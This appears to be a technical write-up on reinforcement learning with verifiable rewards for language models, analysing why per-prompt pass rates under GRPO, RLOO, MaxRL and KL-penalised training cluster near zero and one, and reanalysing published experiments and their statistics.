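Sometimes two rollouts are enough, though. In an example from Tian and colleagues, coins are each flipped twice, and the four possible outcomes (HH, HT, TH and TT) each occur a quarter of the time. Half the pairs are therefore mixed, which is the most possible when the average bias is 0.5. Any variation in bias between coins would lower that share, so almost every coin must be close to fair. This includes the coins that landed heads twice, although their own results suggest a bias of 1.

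### A worked case: Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and reported how often all attempts in a group got the same result. At the start of a run with groups of two, both attempts failed on 57.5% of prompts and both passed on 22.5%. The other 20% had one pass and one failure, so the average pass rate was 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.325.

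These shares add up to 80% uniform groups. Yet Nie and colleagues report a uniform rate of 0.90. They don't spell out the calculation, but 0.90 is exactly what comes out if the two-rollout shares go into the formula as though they were true pass rates. Prompts with 0/2 or 2/2 then count as certain to give uniform groups, and prompts with 1/2 count as having p = 0.5 and a 50% chance of one:

$$0.575 + 0.225 + 0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

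This looks like the same excess as in Big-Math, but much larger because each estimate uses two rollouts instead of 64. The observed 0.80 is already an unbiased estimate of the uniform rate, so no formula is needed.

Their point still holds after the correction. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.325, 56% of groups would be uniform, so unequal difficulty still adds 24 percentage points. The uniform share is about 43% higher than expected from the average pass rate, not 60% higher as they report. They also say the model never generates a correct answer on 57.5% of prompts, but two failures on a prompt can't establish that.

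To match these shares, a beta distribution needs an average p of 0.325 and an average p² of 0.225, since p² is the chance that both rollouts pass. These averages give roughly Beta(0.27, 0.57), which is U-shaped with more weight near zero than near one. The table compares this distribution's predictions with those for a training set where every prompt is equally hard.

| Group size | Uniform groups if every p = 0.325 | Uniform groups under Beta(0.27, 0.57) | Uniform groups in the logs |
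|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 80% (fitted) | 80% |
| 4 | 22% | 64% | 69% (a different run) |
| 8 | 4% | 51% | not reported |

Under this fit, about 35% of prompts have pass rates below 0.05 and about 7% have pass rates above 0.95. Those prompts account for roughly half of the uniform groups at G = 2. The other half come from prompts in between whose two rollouts happened to agree. So the pile-up in the log is about twice as large as the pile-up in the pass rates, if we take the beta shape seriously. (Two moments say little about the tails, so "roughly half" could be some way off.)

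At G = 4, the fit predicts that about 48% of groups are all-fail and 15% are all-pass. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four from a different run, of which 54.75% were all-fail and 14.5% were all-pass. The all-pass share is close to the prediction, but the all-fail share is about six points higher.

A different distribution of pass rates would not close this gap. If u = p(1−p), the chance of a mixed group is 2u at G = 2 and 4u − 2u² at G = 4. A 20% mixed share at G = 2 means that u averages 0.10. Since u is at most 0.25, the average of u² must be between 0.01 and 0.025. For any distribution, the mixed share at G = 4 is then between 35% and 38%, which leaves 62% to 65% of groups uniform, compared with 69% in the log.

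Chance could easily account for the difference. Nie and colleagues don't report how many prompts the G = 2 shares are based on, but 57.5% is 23/40 and 22.5% is 9/40, so there may have been as few as 40. With 40 prompts, one fewer mixed group would have made the two logs agree.

The samples also differ in ways that make a close match hard to interpret. The G = 2 shares come from the start of training, while the G = 4 log covers 200 steps in which the model's pass rates were changing, and the two runs used different training rules. The model's improvement does not explain the excess, because Nie and colleagues report that uniform groups were even more common early in the G = 4 run, when their share was often above 75%.

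The prompts at zero may not all be hard, either. The untrained model solved only 25.5% of the GSM8K test problems when it always chose the most probable next token. But it passed 81.4% of single attempts on a sample of 200 test questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper doesn't explain this difference. The G = 4 training runs cut answers off at 256 tokens, and if many answers needed more than that, some of the all-fail groups came from problems the model could have solved with a higher limit.

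## Why does training push pass rates toward zero and one?

In the fit to the GSM8K results, pass rates were already concentrated near zero and one at the start of the run. Differences in difficulty between prompts can cause this before training, and a short calculation gives the size required. Training then changes each prompt's pass rate at a speed that depends on its current value.

### Two peaks before any training

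As before, let θ be a prompt's log-odds of passing, and suppose θ is normally distributed across the training set with mean μ and standard deviation s. The density of the pass rate p is the density of θ divided by p(1−p), the rate at which p changes with θ. This division accounts for the squeezing of very hard and very easy prompts towards 0 and 1.

To find the peaks, take the logarithm of that density and set its derivative to zero. Since 2p − 1 = tanh(θ/2), this gives

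$$\theta - \mu = s^2 \tanh(\theta/2)$$

When μ = 0, half the prompts have pass rates below 0.5, and θ = 0 is a solution for every s. The right-hand side has slope s²/2 at zero and flattens out in both directions. If s²/2 is at most 1, the two sides meet only at zero, and the pass rates have a single peak at 0.5. If s²/2 is larger than 1, the two sides also meet at two other points, which are the peaks, and 0.5 becomes a local minimum. So the pass rates have two peaks exactly when s > √2 ≈ 1.41.

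This condition is mild. At s = √2, about 67% of prompts have pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, so two peaks appear once roughly a third of the prompts fall outside that range.

If the training set is too easy or too hard on average, one of the peaks disappears. Both survive as long as

$$|\mu| < s^2 r - 2\,\text{artanh}(r), \qquad r = \sqrt{1 - 2/s^2}$$

With s = 2, that allows a median pass rate between 0.26 and 0.74. With s = 3, the range is 0.006 to 0.994.

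Adding the same amount to every prompt's log-odds moves prompts from the lower peak to the upper one but leaves the spread s unchanged. With s = 3 and μ = −2, about 47% of prompts have pass rates below 0.1 and 8% have pass rates above 0.9. Adding 4 to every prompt's log-odds swaps these two figures and leaves the share in between at 45%. The shift enlarges the upper peak, but the lower peak already existed.

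Stretching the log-odds, by contrast, can create peaks. If s = 1, the pass rates have one peak, and multiplying every θ by 1.5 gives them two. Sharpening stretches the log-odds. For example, sampling at a lower temperature makes probable outputs even more probable, without involving a verifier. If a prompt has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, halving the temperature squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which doubles the log-odds. A pass rate of 0.6 becomes 0.69, and a pass rate of 0.4 becomes 0.31.

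The dividing line is at 0.5 only when there are two possible answers. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong ones have 0.1 each, squaring and rescaling raises the right answer to 0.73. Mild sharpening can also raise the probability of a right answer that is a close second. With enough sharpening, though, the pass rate goes towards 1 if the model's most probable answer is right and towards 0 if it is wrong.

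### How fast a single prompt climbs

Training against a verifier should raise every prompt's pass rate. Whether this shifts the distribution upward or stretches it depends on how fast the pass rates rise relative to one another.

Give one prompt its own log-odds parameter θ and let training climb some objective J(p). Then θ changes at the rate dJ/dθ = J′(p)·p(1−p), and p changes p(1−p) times as fast as θ does:

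$$\frac{dp}{dt} = J'(p)\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes training methods by the weight J′(p), which depends only on the pass rate p. Plain expected reward has J = p and weight 1. The paper's method, MaxRL, approximates J = log p, which has weight 1/p. The function log p equals minus the sum of (1−p)^k/k over all k ≥ 1. Plain expected reward uses only the first term of this sum, and MaxRL uses more terms as the number of rollouts grows.

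For GRPO, the speed follows from the result that Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity, which says that the update from a mixed group is the group's standard deviation times a contrast between accepted and rejected rollouts. With a single log-odds parameter the contrast is exactly 1, so θ moves by the standard deviation itself, which is √(p(1−p)) in a large group. This corresponds to J = 2 arcsin √p, and the three speeds are:

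- **Plain expected reward:** dp/dt = (p(1−p))²
- **GRPO:** dp/dt = (p(1−p))^1.5
- **Log-likelihood:** dp/dt = p(1−p)²

Integrating one over the speed gives the time a prompt takes to get from one pass rate to another.

| Stretch | Plain expected reward | GRPO, large groups | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 11 | 13 |
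| 0.9 to 0.99 | 95 | 14 | 92 |

The learning rate sets the unit of time, so times can only be compared within a column. Under plain expected reward, a prompt takes 34 times as long to go from a pass rate of 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.1 to 0.9. It takes four times as long under GRPO and less than a fifth as long under the log-likelihood.

A prompt's pass rate rises slowly until it reaches about 0.1, quickly from there to 0.9, and slowly again after that, so few prompts have intermediate pass rates at any given moment. The slow start also explains why the hardest prompts lag behind the others, except when the training objective is the log-likelihood.

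We can apply these speeds to a whole training set by starting with the hard one above (s = 3, μ = −2), letting each prompt follow its equation, and stopping when half the prompts have pass rates above 0.9.

| | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Plain expected reward | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| GRPO, large groups | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Log-likelihood | about 0% | 50% | 50% |

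Every prompt's pass rate has improved in all three cases, and the verifier made no mistakes. Training with plain expected reward or GRPO still leaves many prompts near zero, many near one, and few in between. Training with the log-likelihood leaves no peak near zero.

The difference comes from how fast each objective raises the log-odds of a prompt with pass rate p. The speed is p(1−p) under plain expected reward, √(p(1−p)) under GRPO and 1−p under the log-likelihood. When p is small, 1−p is close to 1, so the log-likelihood raises the log-odds of all hard prompts at nearly the same speed. Plain expected reward and GRPO raise the log-odds much faster for a prompt at 0.1 than for one at 0.001, so the gap between them widens.

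Pass rates can form two peaks even if they start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. After any amount of training under the plain or GRPO equation, the density has one peak at zero and another further up, then falls towards one. Under the log-likelihood equation, the same start gives a single peak. With an even start, the density after training is the speed at a prompt's old pass rate divided by the speed at its new one. For small p, the plain and GRPO speeds increase faster than in proportion to p, which leaves a peak at zero. That peak is small when pass rates start out evenly spread, with only about 3% of prompts still below 0.1 after five units of GRPO time.

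GRPO's weight on each unit of improvement in p is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is largest near zero and one. But p hardly changes with θ there, so the resulting update, √(p(1−p)), is largest in the middle. Bay and Yearick are describing the weight when they report a bias toward the extremes. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) are describing the update when they write that GRPO and its relatives focus on prompts of intermediate difficulty and downgrade very easy and very hard ones. They propose giving more weight to prompts with low pass rates. Under GRPO, hard prompts still get smaller updates than intermediate ones, though the difference is proportionally smaller than under plain expected reward.

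### What groups of eight do to the hard tail

The GRPO column in the table of times assumes large groups. With eight rollouts, GRPO loses most of its speed advantage on hard prompts. At a very low pass rate p, a group has a probability of about 8p of containing a single success, which produces an update of √7/8 regardless of p. The expected update to θ is therefore about √7·p, so it shrinks in proportion to p rather than √p. Raising the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 340 units of time instead of 43. In this range, GRPO with groups of eight is equivalent to training on plain expected reward with a learning rate 2.6 times as high.

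MaxRL has the same problem, since it also computes no gradient for a prompt without a success. With N rollouts, its practical version keeps N − 1 terms of the sum, so with eight rollouts the weight can't exceed 7, whereas 1/p would be 1,000 at p = 0.001. Raising the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.01 then takes about 130 units, instead of the 2.3 it would take with a weight of 1/p. MaxRL only approaches the log-likelihood's speed when the number of rollouts is large compared with 1/p.

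These are averages, and many individual prompts do worse. A prompt with p = 0.001 produces a success in a group of eight about once in 125 visits. If a run visits each prompt ten times, 92% of such prompts never produce a success, so their own groups never change their pass rates.

Hard prompts do catch up if training visits them often enough. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts for 150 steps with groups of eight, taking starting difficulties from Big-Math. Each prompt had its own log-odds parameter, so training on one could not affect another. The quarter of the prompts that were hardest at the start reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The lower peak is temporary under these conditions, which favor hard prompts by giving every prompt a fresh group at every step.

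### How pass rates can fall

None of the three speeds is ever negative. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) states more generally that no pass rate ever goes down if each prompt has its own independent policy and training follows exact gradients. Under these conditions, the peak at low pass rates can shrink slowly but can't grow.

In the one-parameter model, an unlucky group can't lower a prompt's pass rate. A group with no successes leaves θ unchanged, and a mixed group raises θ by the standard deviation of its rewards. So if the number of prompts near zero rises during training, the explanation has to involve something the model leaves out, such as the fact that real prompts share weights and have more than one right answer.

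Liu's main theorem concerns sharing. The model in the theorem has a set of solution strategies, and it uses strategy j with probability w_j on every prompt. Strategy j solves prompt x with probability q_xj, so the prompt's pass rate is

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

Training multiplies each strategy's probability w_j by e^(τf_j) and rescales, where f_j is the strategy's average success over all prompts and τ measures how long training has run. Probability therefore shifts from strategies that work on few prompts to strategies that work on many.

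Suppose, for example, that a model has two strategies, the verifier is accurate, and there is no exploit. Strategy A solves only 70% of the prompts, and strategy B solves only the other 30%. If the model starts by using each strategy half the time, every prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and the distribution has one peak. At τ = 5, the pass rate is 0.88 on A's prompts and 0.12 on B's. At τ = 10, the rates are 0.98 and 0.02, so the distribution now has two peaks, and the average pass rate has risen from 0.50 to 0.69.

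The theorem generalises this example. It assumes exclusive specialization, which means that every strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can. Under this assumption, every update that raises the average pass rate lowers the pass rate of some prompt. This is because the probabilities w_j add up to one, so if one strategy's probability rises, another strategy's must fall, which lowers the pass rates of the prompts that only this other strategy can solve.

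Liu also gives the exact condition for when a gain must have a loser. It is that one can attach a positive price to each prompt so that all strategies earn the same total:

$$\sum_x y_x\, q_{xj} = \text{the same value for every } j$$

If such weights exist, any reallocation among strategies leaves the weighted sum of pass rates unchanged, so a gain on one prompt requires a loss on another. In the example, A's 70% and B's 30% would have the same weighted total.

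Exclusive specialization is a strong assumption, and a natural weaker one isn't enough. Here are three strategies and three prompts, where each strategy is the best one for exactly one prompt:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Strategy 3 is nearly as good as the specialists on their own prompts. If the model moves probability to strategy 3 from strategies 1 and 2 in the ratio 6 to 4, the pass rate stays the same on prompt 1, rises slightly on prompt 2 and rises a lot on prompt 3. Similarly, if one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every prompt, moving probability to it doesn't lower any pass rate.

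That last case matters because a language model can read the prompt. In Liu's model the probabilities w_j are the same for all prompts, so it can't use strategy A on the problems that suit A and strategy B on those that suit B. Identifying the kind of problem and then choosing the right method would itself be a strategy that beats all the others, and if a model can learn it, the theorem no longer applies. How closely real training resembles the theorem therefore depends on how well a model can match its methods to problems, which Liu doesn't measure. Liu checks the theorem on randomly generated tables of success rates, and the one application to real models uses published pass@k curves for Qwen2.5-7B. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems, GRPO's lead over the untrained model shrinks from 14.9 points with one attempt to −0.8 points with 256. On the easier MATH500, the curves don't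 cross within 256 attempts. These results are compatible with the theorem, but a gap of 0.8 points could have many other explanations.

Pass rates also need not fall on the prompts that were already hard. Liu gets that result by further assuming that the hardest prompts depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. All of those strategies lose probability, so the lowest pass rate in the training set falls further. If a widely useful strategy also works on the hardest prompts, pass rates fall on some other prompts instead, perhaps ones that already had high pass rates.

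### When a group misses the rare solutions

Small groups can make a model lose a strategy even when the strategy works. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider a prompt with pass rate p, of which a part τ (a new use of the letter) comes from rare correct solutions. A mixed group of G rollouts changes the model, and it does so without any evidence for the rare solutions if none of them is in the group. The probability of this is

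$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout is a rare solution, and the other two remove the uniform groups. The probability is highest at intermediate group sizes and low at both extremes, because very small groups are often uniform and very large groups usually contain a rare solution.

Plyusov and colleagues then work out how such a group changes the probabilities in a model with a finite list of possible answers. Suppose the right answers are A, with probability 0.5, and B, with probability 0.1, and the wrong answer C has probability 0.4. The group contains A and C but not B. For a small step of size c, their update rule raises A by 0.105c, lowers C by 0.096c and lowers B by 0.009c. The pass rate rises by 0.096c, but the rare right answer becomes rarer, because the probabilities must add up to one and the group contained no sample of B to reward.

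The prompt's pass rate rose, so this doesn't by itself push it towards zero. The harm occurs on other prompts, if B's method is the only one that works on them, as in Liu's theorem.

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes and measured the average pass@1 and pass@256 on six math benchmarks. The second column of this table gives the value of their formula for a prompt with p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02.

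| Group size | Mixed group misses the rare solutions | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 48% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

The formula peaks about where pass@256 is lowest, but a different τ would move the peak, so the agreement is suggestive at best. The drop in pass@256 from 70.5 to 64.1 at group size eight is more useful. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 still has a pass@256 of 92%, so the average can fall that far only if some problems have dropped well below one success in a hundred. On those benchmarks, the share of problems with very low pass rates grew while the average pass rate more than tripled.

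Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − k/G)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so that groups with many successes count for less. At group size eight, it raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. They take this as support for their account of missed solutions. But ordinary GRPO reached a pass@256 of 69.2 when they lowered its learning rate to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates. Lowering the learning rate alone therefore produced about five of the six points gained. Any explanation based on how far the model has moved would also predict this.

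They also trained models on mazes where only the shortest path counts as correct, so a maze has no alternative solutions to lose, and a wrong answer can't exploit the reward. Pass@256 still got worse during GRPO training, so the model must have lost the ability to solve some mazes within 256 attempts. At one group size, GRPO's final pass@1 was 75.8%, and its pass@256 was at most 76.9%, the highest value at any group size. Because a maze with a middling pass rate would add far more to pass@256 than to pass@1, a gap of at most 1.1 points means that at most about one maze in nine can have a pass rate between 0.02 and 0.9. The model solved nearly all the others almost every time or almost never.

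### How a KL penalty holds pass rates back

Many trainers penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved. With plain expected reward, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by e^(1/β) and rescales. In log-odds,

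$$\theta^* = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

which is a common shift. With β = 0.5, a prompt that starts at 0.5 stops at 0.88, and one that starts at 0.01 stops at 0.07. The penalty keeps both away from the ends, and the spread of the log-odds is the same after training as before.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, assumes that every round of training finds the best possible policy given the pass rate p from the previous round, and leaves out GRPO's clipping of large updates. Rewritten in log-odds, the result is

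$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The shift is now larger for prompts near 0 or 1 than for those in the middle. A pass rate that reproduces itself in this equation is a fixed point, and Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than the reference pass rate.

With β = 2, reference pass rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 lead to fixed points of about 0.07, 0.26 and 0.76. But a prompt that starts above about 0.66 has no fixed point between 0 and 1, and its pass rate goes to 1. As p approaches 1, the standard deviation shrinks and the shift grows until the penalty can no longer offset it. So a penalty of this strength can hold down pass rates on prompts that start low or in the middle while an upper peak still forms. Mroueh also finds that with β = 5 and a reference pass rate of 0.001,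 the sequence of pass rates doesn't converge.

At weaker penalties, the fixed points hardly limit the pass rate. The smallest possible shift is 2/β, which is 20 units of log-odds at β = 0.1, enough to take even a prompt with a one-in-a-million pass rate above 0.99. Mroueh used β = 0.1 to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one pass through the data, with groups of 16. The average pass rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The equation gives the pass rate that exact optimisation would reach, and a short run on a small model stops far below it, for reasons that have little to do with the penalty.

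The 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* extends the comparison to GRPO variants that stay close mainly to the most recent model rather than the original one, and also considers noisy feedback.

Of the individual questions Mroueh followed during the run, some went quickly to a pass rate of 1, some oscillated, as the equation allows, and those with a reference pass rate of zero barely moved. Mroueh estimated each rate from 50 samples, so a measured zero could still be a true rate of 1% or 2%. The training rollouts also used a temperature of 0.1, which greatly stretches the log-odds. If the evaluation used the same setting, some of those questions may have measured zero only because the model rarely gave its second most likely answer.

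## What shapes have been measured in training runs?

A measured histogram of pass rates is more informative when each prompt has more rollouts. If a prompt has no successes in n rollouts, its pass rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. The same upper bound applies to the failure rate when all n rollouts succeed.

| Rollouts per prompt | Highest pass rate compatible with no successes | Chance of no successes when p = 0.01 |
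|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 8% |

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested how many prompts with no correct answers still had none after more attempts. The study compared released language models trained with reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. In 121 cases, the trained model solved a physics problem that its base model had got wrong eight times out of eight. With 56 more attempts per problem, the base models solved 87 of the 121. These problems were probably easier than the average all-fail prompt, since a model trained from the base model could solve them. Even so, a bar at 0/8 clearly contains many prompts that the model can sometimes solve.

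### Two peaks under GRPO and RLOO, but not under MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives the most direct account of two peaks forming during training. It compares MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which scores each rollout against the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO and RLOO drove the per-prompt pass rates to 0 and 1, while under MaxRL they stayed widely spread throughout training, as the equations for the three objectives predict.

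One of the paper's experiments trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small open language model, on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set). GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and their pass@k fell substantially with further training. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at about 30 epochs, and kept its pass@k above the base model's for much of the run. For this model, the paper counts prompts with at least one success in 128 rollouts. If its histograms use the same rollouts, the bar at zero can include prompts with true pass rates of up to about 2%.

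The paper conjectures that GRPO loses pass@k partly because its weight on each unit of improvement rises again as p approaches 1. But RLOO gives every pass rate the same weight and still produces two peaks, so two peaks can form without that rise.

A maze experiment in the same paper makes it less likely that the peaks come from memorising problems repeated over fifty epochs. A transformer with about 3 million parameters trained for 9,000 steps on 256 mazes per step, drawn from a million different mazes, so each maze came up only about twice. On 256 new mazes, pass@1 and pass@k were almost equal at the end of training with GRPO and RLOO. As with the mazes of Plyusov and colleagues, this requires nearly every maze to have a pass rate close to 0 or 1. With MaxRL, a substantial gap between pass@1 and pass@k remained.

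The paper's larger models, Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, show part of the same difference. With 16 rollouts per prompt, MaxRL had more prompts with at least one success than GRPO throughout training. This describes only the bar at zero, which can include prompts the model sometimes solves, because a prompt with a 17% pass rate still has about a 5% chance of no successes in 16 rollouts.

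Chen and colleagues found that the training objective also matters at 7 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set, about 7,500 competition problems, for 20 epochs with eight rollouts per problem, and sampled 256 answers to each test problem. On OlympiadBench, plain REINFORCE lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%. A variant that gives accepted rollouts less weight lowered it by only 3.9 points in one of the paper's tables and 4.8 in another. Both methods raised pass@1 on MATH-500 to about 76%. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, so small differences between methods may be noise, but the gap of five or six points on OlympiadBench is less likely to be.

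### The upper peak grows fastest on training prompts

During the same 20 epochs, the share of training problems with seven or eight successes out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Chen and colleagues don't report the final share with no successes, but their other results put an upper limit on it. By the end, the verifier accepted 77.1% of all training rollouts. Problems with seven or eight successes account for at most 64.3 of those 77.1 points, so at least 12.8 points must come from problems with one to six successes. Those problems must make up at least 17% of the training set, which leaves at most about 19% with no successes. The histogram therefore has a tall peak near a pass rate of one and, at most, a much smaller peak at zero.

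Some of that upper peak reflects familiarity with the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, the acceptance rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap between training and test questions without reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math was fine-tuned on up to eight of its own correct answers to each MATH training question. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training questions, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on the test questions. A histogram of pass rates can therefore gain a large upper peak on training prompts that would barely appear on new prompts.

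Pass rates can also spread out while the average reward stays steady. On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, Chen and colleagues measured an average pass@1 of 37.3% at epoch 5 and 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems must have become much harder for the model while others became easier.

### How questions move between bins

Kim and colleagues also followed individual questions through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH training set, collected 256 responses to each question before and after training, and sorted the questions into bins by the number of correct responses. These are their results for the smaller model on MATH-500:

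| Correct responses before training | Same bin or lower after training | Higher bin after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 of 256 | 78% | 22% |
| 5–16 of 256 | 67% | 33% |
| 65–128 of 256 | 17% | 83% |

Most questions that the model had solved a quarter to half of the time rose to pass rates above one half, which thinned the middle of the histogram. Most questions that it had solved only a few times kept about the same pass rate.

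The average gains on the training questions follow the same pattern. The success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points in the 65–128 bin, 24.7 in the 17–64 bin, 0.6 in the 1–4 bin and 0.5 among questions with no correct responses before training. Log-odds are a fairer scale for pass rates near zero. If each bin's starting average is near its midpoint, the log-odds rose by about 1.6, 1.3 and 0.5 in the 65–128, 17–64 and 1–4 bins, respectively. So training spread the log-odds of these questions further apart, as the equations for plain expected reward and GRPO predict.

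Kim and colleagues go further and conclude that training improves the easier questions "to the detriment of" the hardest ones. Their evidence is that 16.7% of the questions in the 1–4 bin had no correct responses after training. But if the counts from one to four are equally common and match the true pass rates, resampling without any training would drop about 14% of the bin to zero. A question with a true pass rate of 1/256 has no successes in 256 attempts about 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 4/256 about 2% of the time. The bin is also small. The percentages would fit three questions out of 18, or six out of 36.

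Average pass rates rose slightly even in the two lowest bins, so they don't suggest harm either. These results are good evidence that training improves pass rates less on hard questions than on easier ones, but weak evidence that it lowers pass rates on the hard ones.

A smaller experiment by Yang suggests why they stay behind. Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model with 8 billion parameters, on physics problems that it could rarely solve. Training repeatedly on 60 of them raised their average success rate from 0.10 to 0.28. The other 293 hard problems didn't improve, and neither did the problems held out for testing. Yang concludes that reward raises a problem's success rate only after the model has sampled a success on that problem. (An average of 0.28 says little about shape. The 60 problems could all have had success rates near 0.28, or 17 of them could have had rates near one and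 the rest near zero.)

### Problems that enter and leave the solved set

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training can make some problems harder. They tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, three benchmarks outside the training distribution. Before training, the model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. The table shows how many had moved from one group to the other after 20 epochs. For each of these problems, the "correct answers" come from the evaluation, before or after training, that had any.

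| Correct answers in 256 attempts | Entered the solved set | Left the solved set |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Four times as many problems left the solved set as entered it, and the imbalance is larger among problems with several correct answers. If no pass rate had changed, the two evaluations would differ only by sampling noise, and on average as many problems would enter the set as leave it. So the model lost the ability to solve some of these problems within 256 attempts.

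The evidence for gains is thinner. Chen and colleagues estimate the role of noise with an exact test. If a problem has c correct answers across the two evaluations and its pass rate hasn't changed, the probability that all c fall in the later evaluation is

$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer, about 3% for five and below 0.1% for ten. After two epochs, 70 previously unsolved problems had entered the solved set, but 43 of them had only one correct answer. Over six checkpoints, 134 entered at least once, but only four ever had seven or more correct answers. With 265 problems and six chances each, luck could easily produce a few such results. One problem had at least ten correct answers at the end of training, which noise would very rarely produce. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable. Their data support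 this conclusion for only a handful of problems, while the evidence for losses covers many more.

Answer formatting may also account for some of the entries. The paper's main results accept an answer if any boxed expression in the response matches the stored one. Under that rule, the base model solves about 766 of these problems, compared with 711 in the tracking experiment. The tracking experiment probably used a stricter rule, so perhaps 55 of its 265 "unsolved" problems already had a correct answer in the wrong place. A model that learned only to put its final answer in the required place would then appear to have gained new abilities. The losses remain under the more lenient rule, with plain REINFORCE lowering pass@256 across the three benchmarks by about nine points, compared with twelve in the tracking data.

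### A steady share of uniform groups can hide a reversal

The share of uniform groups can stay the same while the larger of the two peaks shifts from all-wrong to all-correct groups. *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford course project by Gupta, reports an example. Gupta trained Qwen-2.5 0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, for 100 steps using RLOO with groups of eight. The share of uniform groups stayed at about 28% throughout. At the start, nearly all of these groups consisted of wrong answers in the right format. By the end, 84% consisted entirely of correct answers.

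The rewards weren't strictly pass/fail, and the flat total depends on the partial credit. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and a response with no readable answer earned 0. A group with only wrong and unreadable answers has no successes, but its rewards differ, so it doesn't count as uniform. Such groups became more common as the share of rollouts with no readable answer rose from 2% to 26%.

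Gupta's test results give a rough idea of what strict pass/fail grading would have shown. On 50 test prompts, pass@8 was 70.8% before reinforcement learning and 71.6% after it, so about 28% of groups of eight would have had no successes at either point. By the end of training, another 24% of groups were all correct, so about half would have been uniform (all wrong or all correct). The true share may be somewhat lower, because Gupta tested at a lower temperature than in training, which probably makes uniform groups more common. Pass@1 doubled over the same period, from 28% to 56%, as the upper peak grew and the lower one stayed about the same size.

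Gupta describes the outcome as "a clean bimodal regime", in which the model either solves a prompt or produces no answer. That describes individual rollouts better than prompts. By the end, 26% of rollouts had no readable answer, but groups made up entirely of such rollouts never exceeded 4% of all groups at any step. Most of the unreadable rollouts must therefore have been in groups that also had readable answers.

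### Zeros that come from running out of tokens

Most of Gupta's unreadable responses were unfinished. In a sample of 2,735, 97.7% ended within five tokens of the 1,024-token limit, while correct responses averaged 338 tokens. A low pass rate can therefore reflect responses cut off by the token limit rather than wrong answers.

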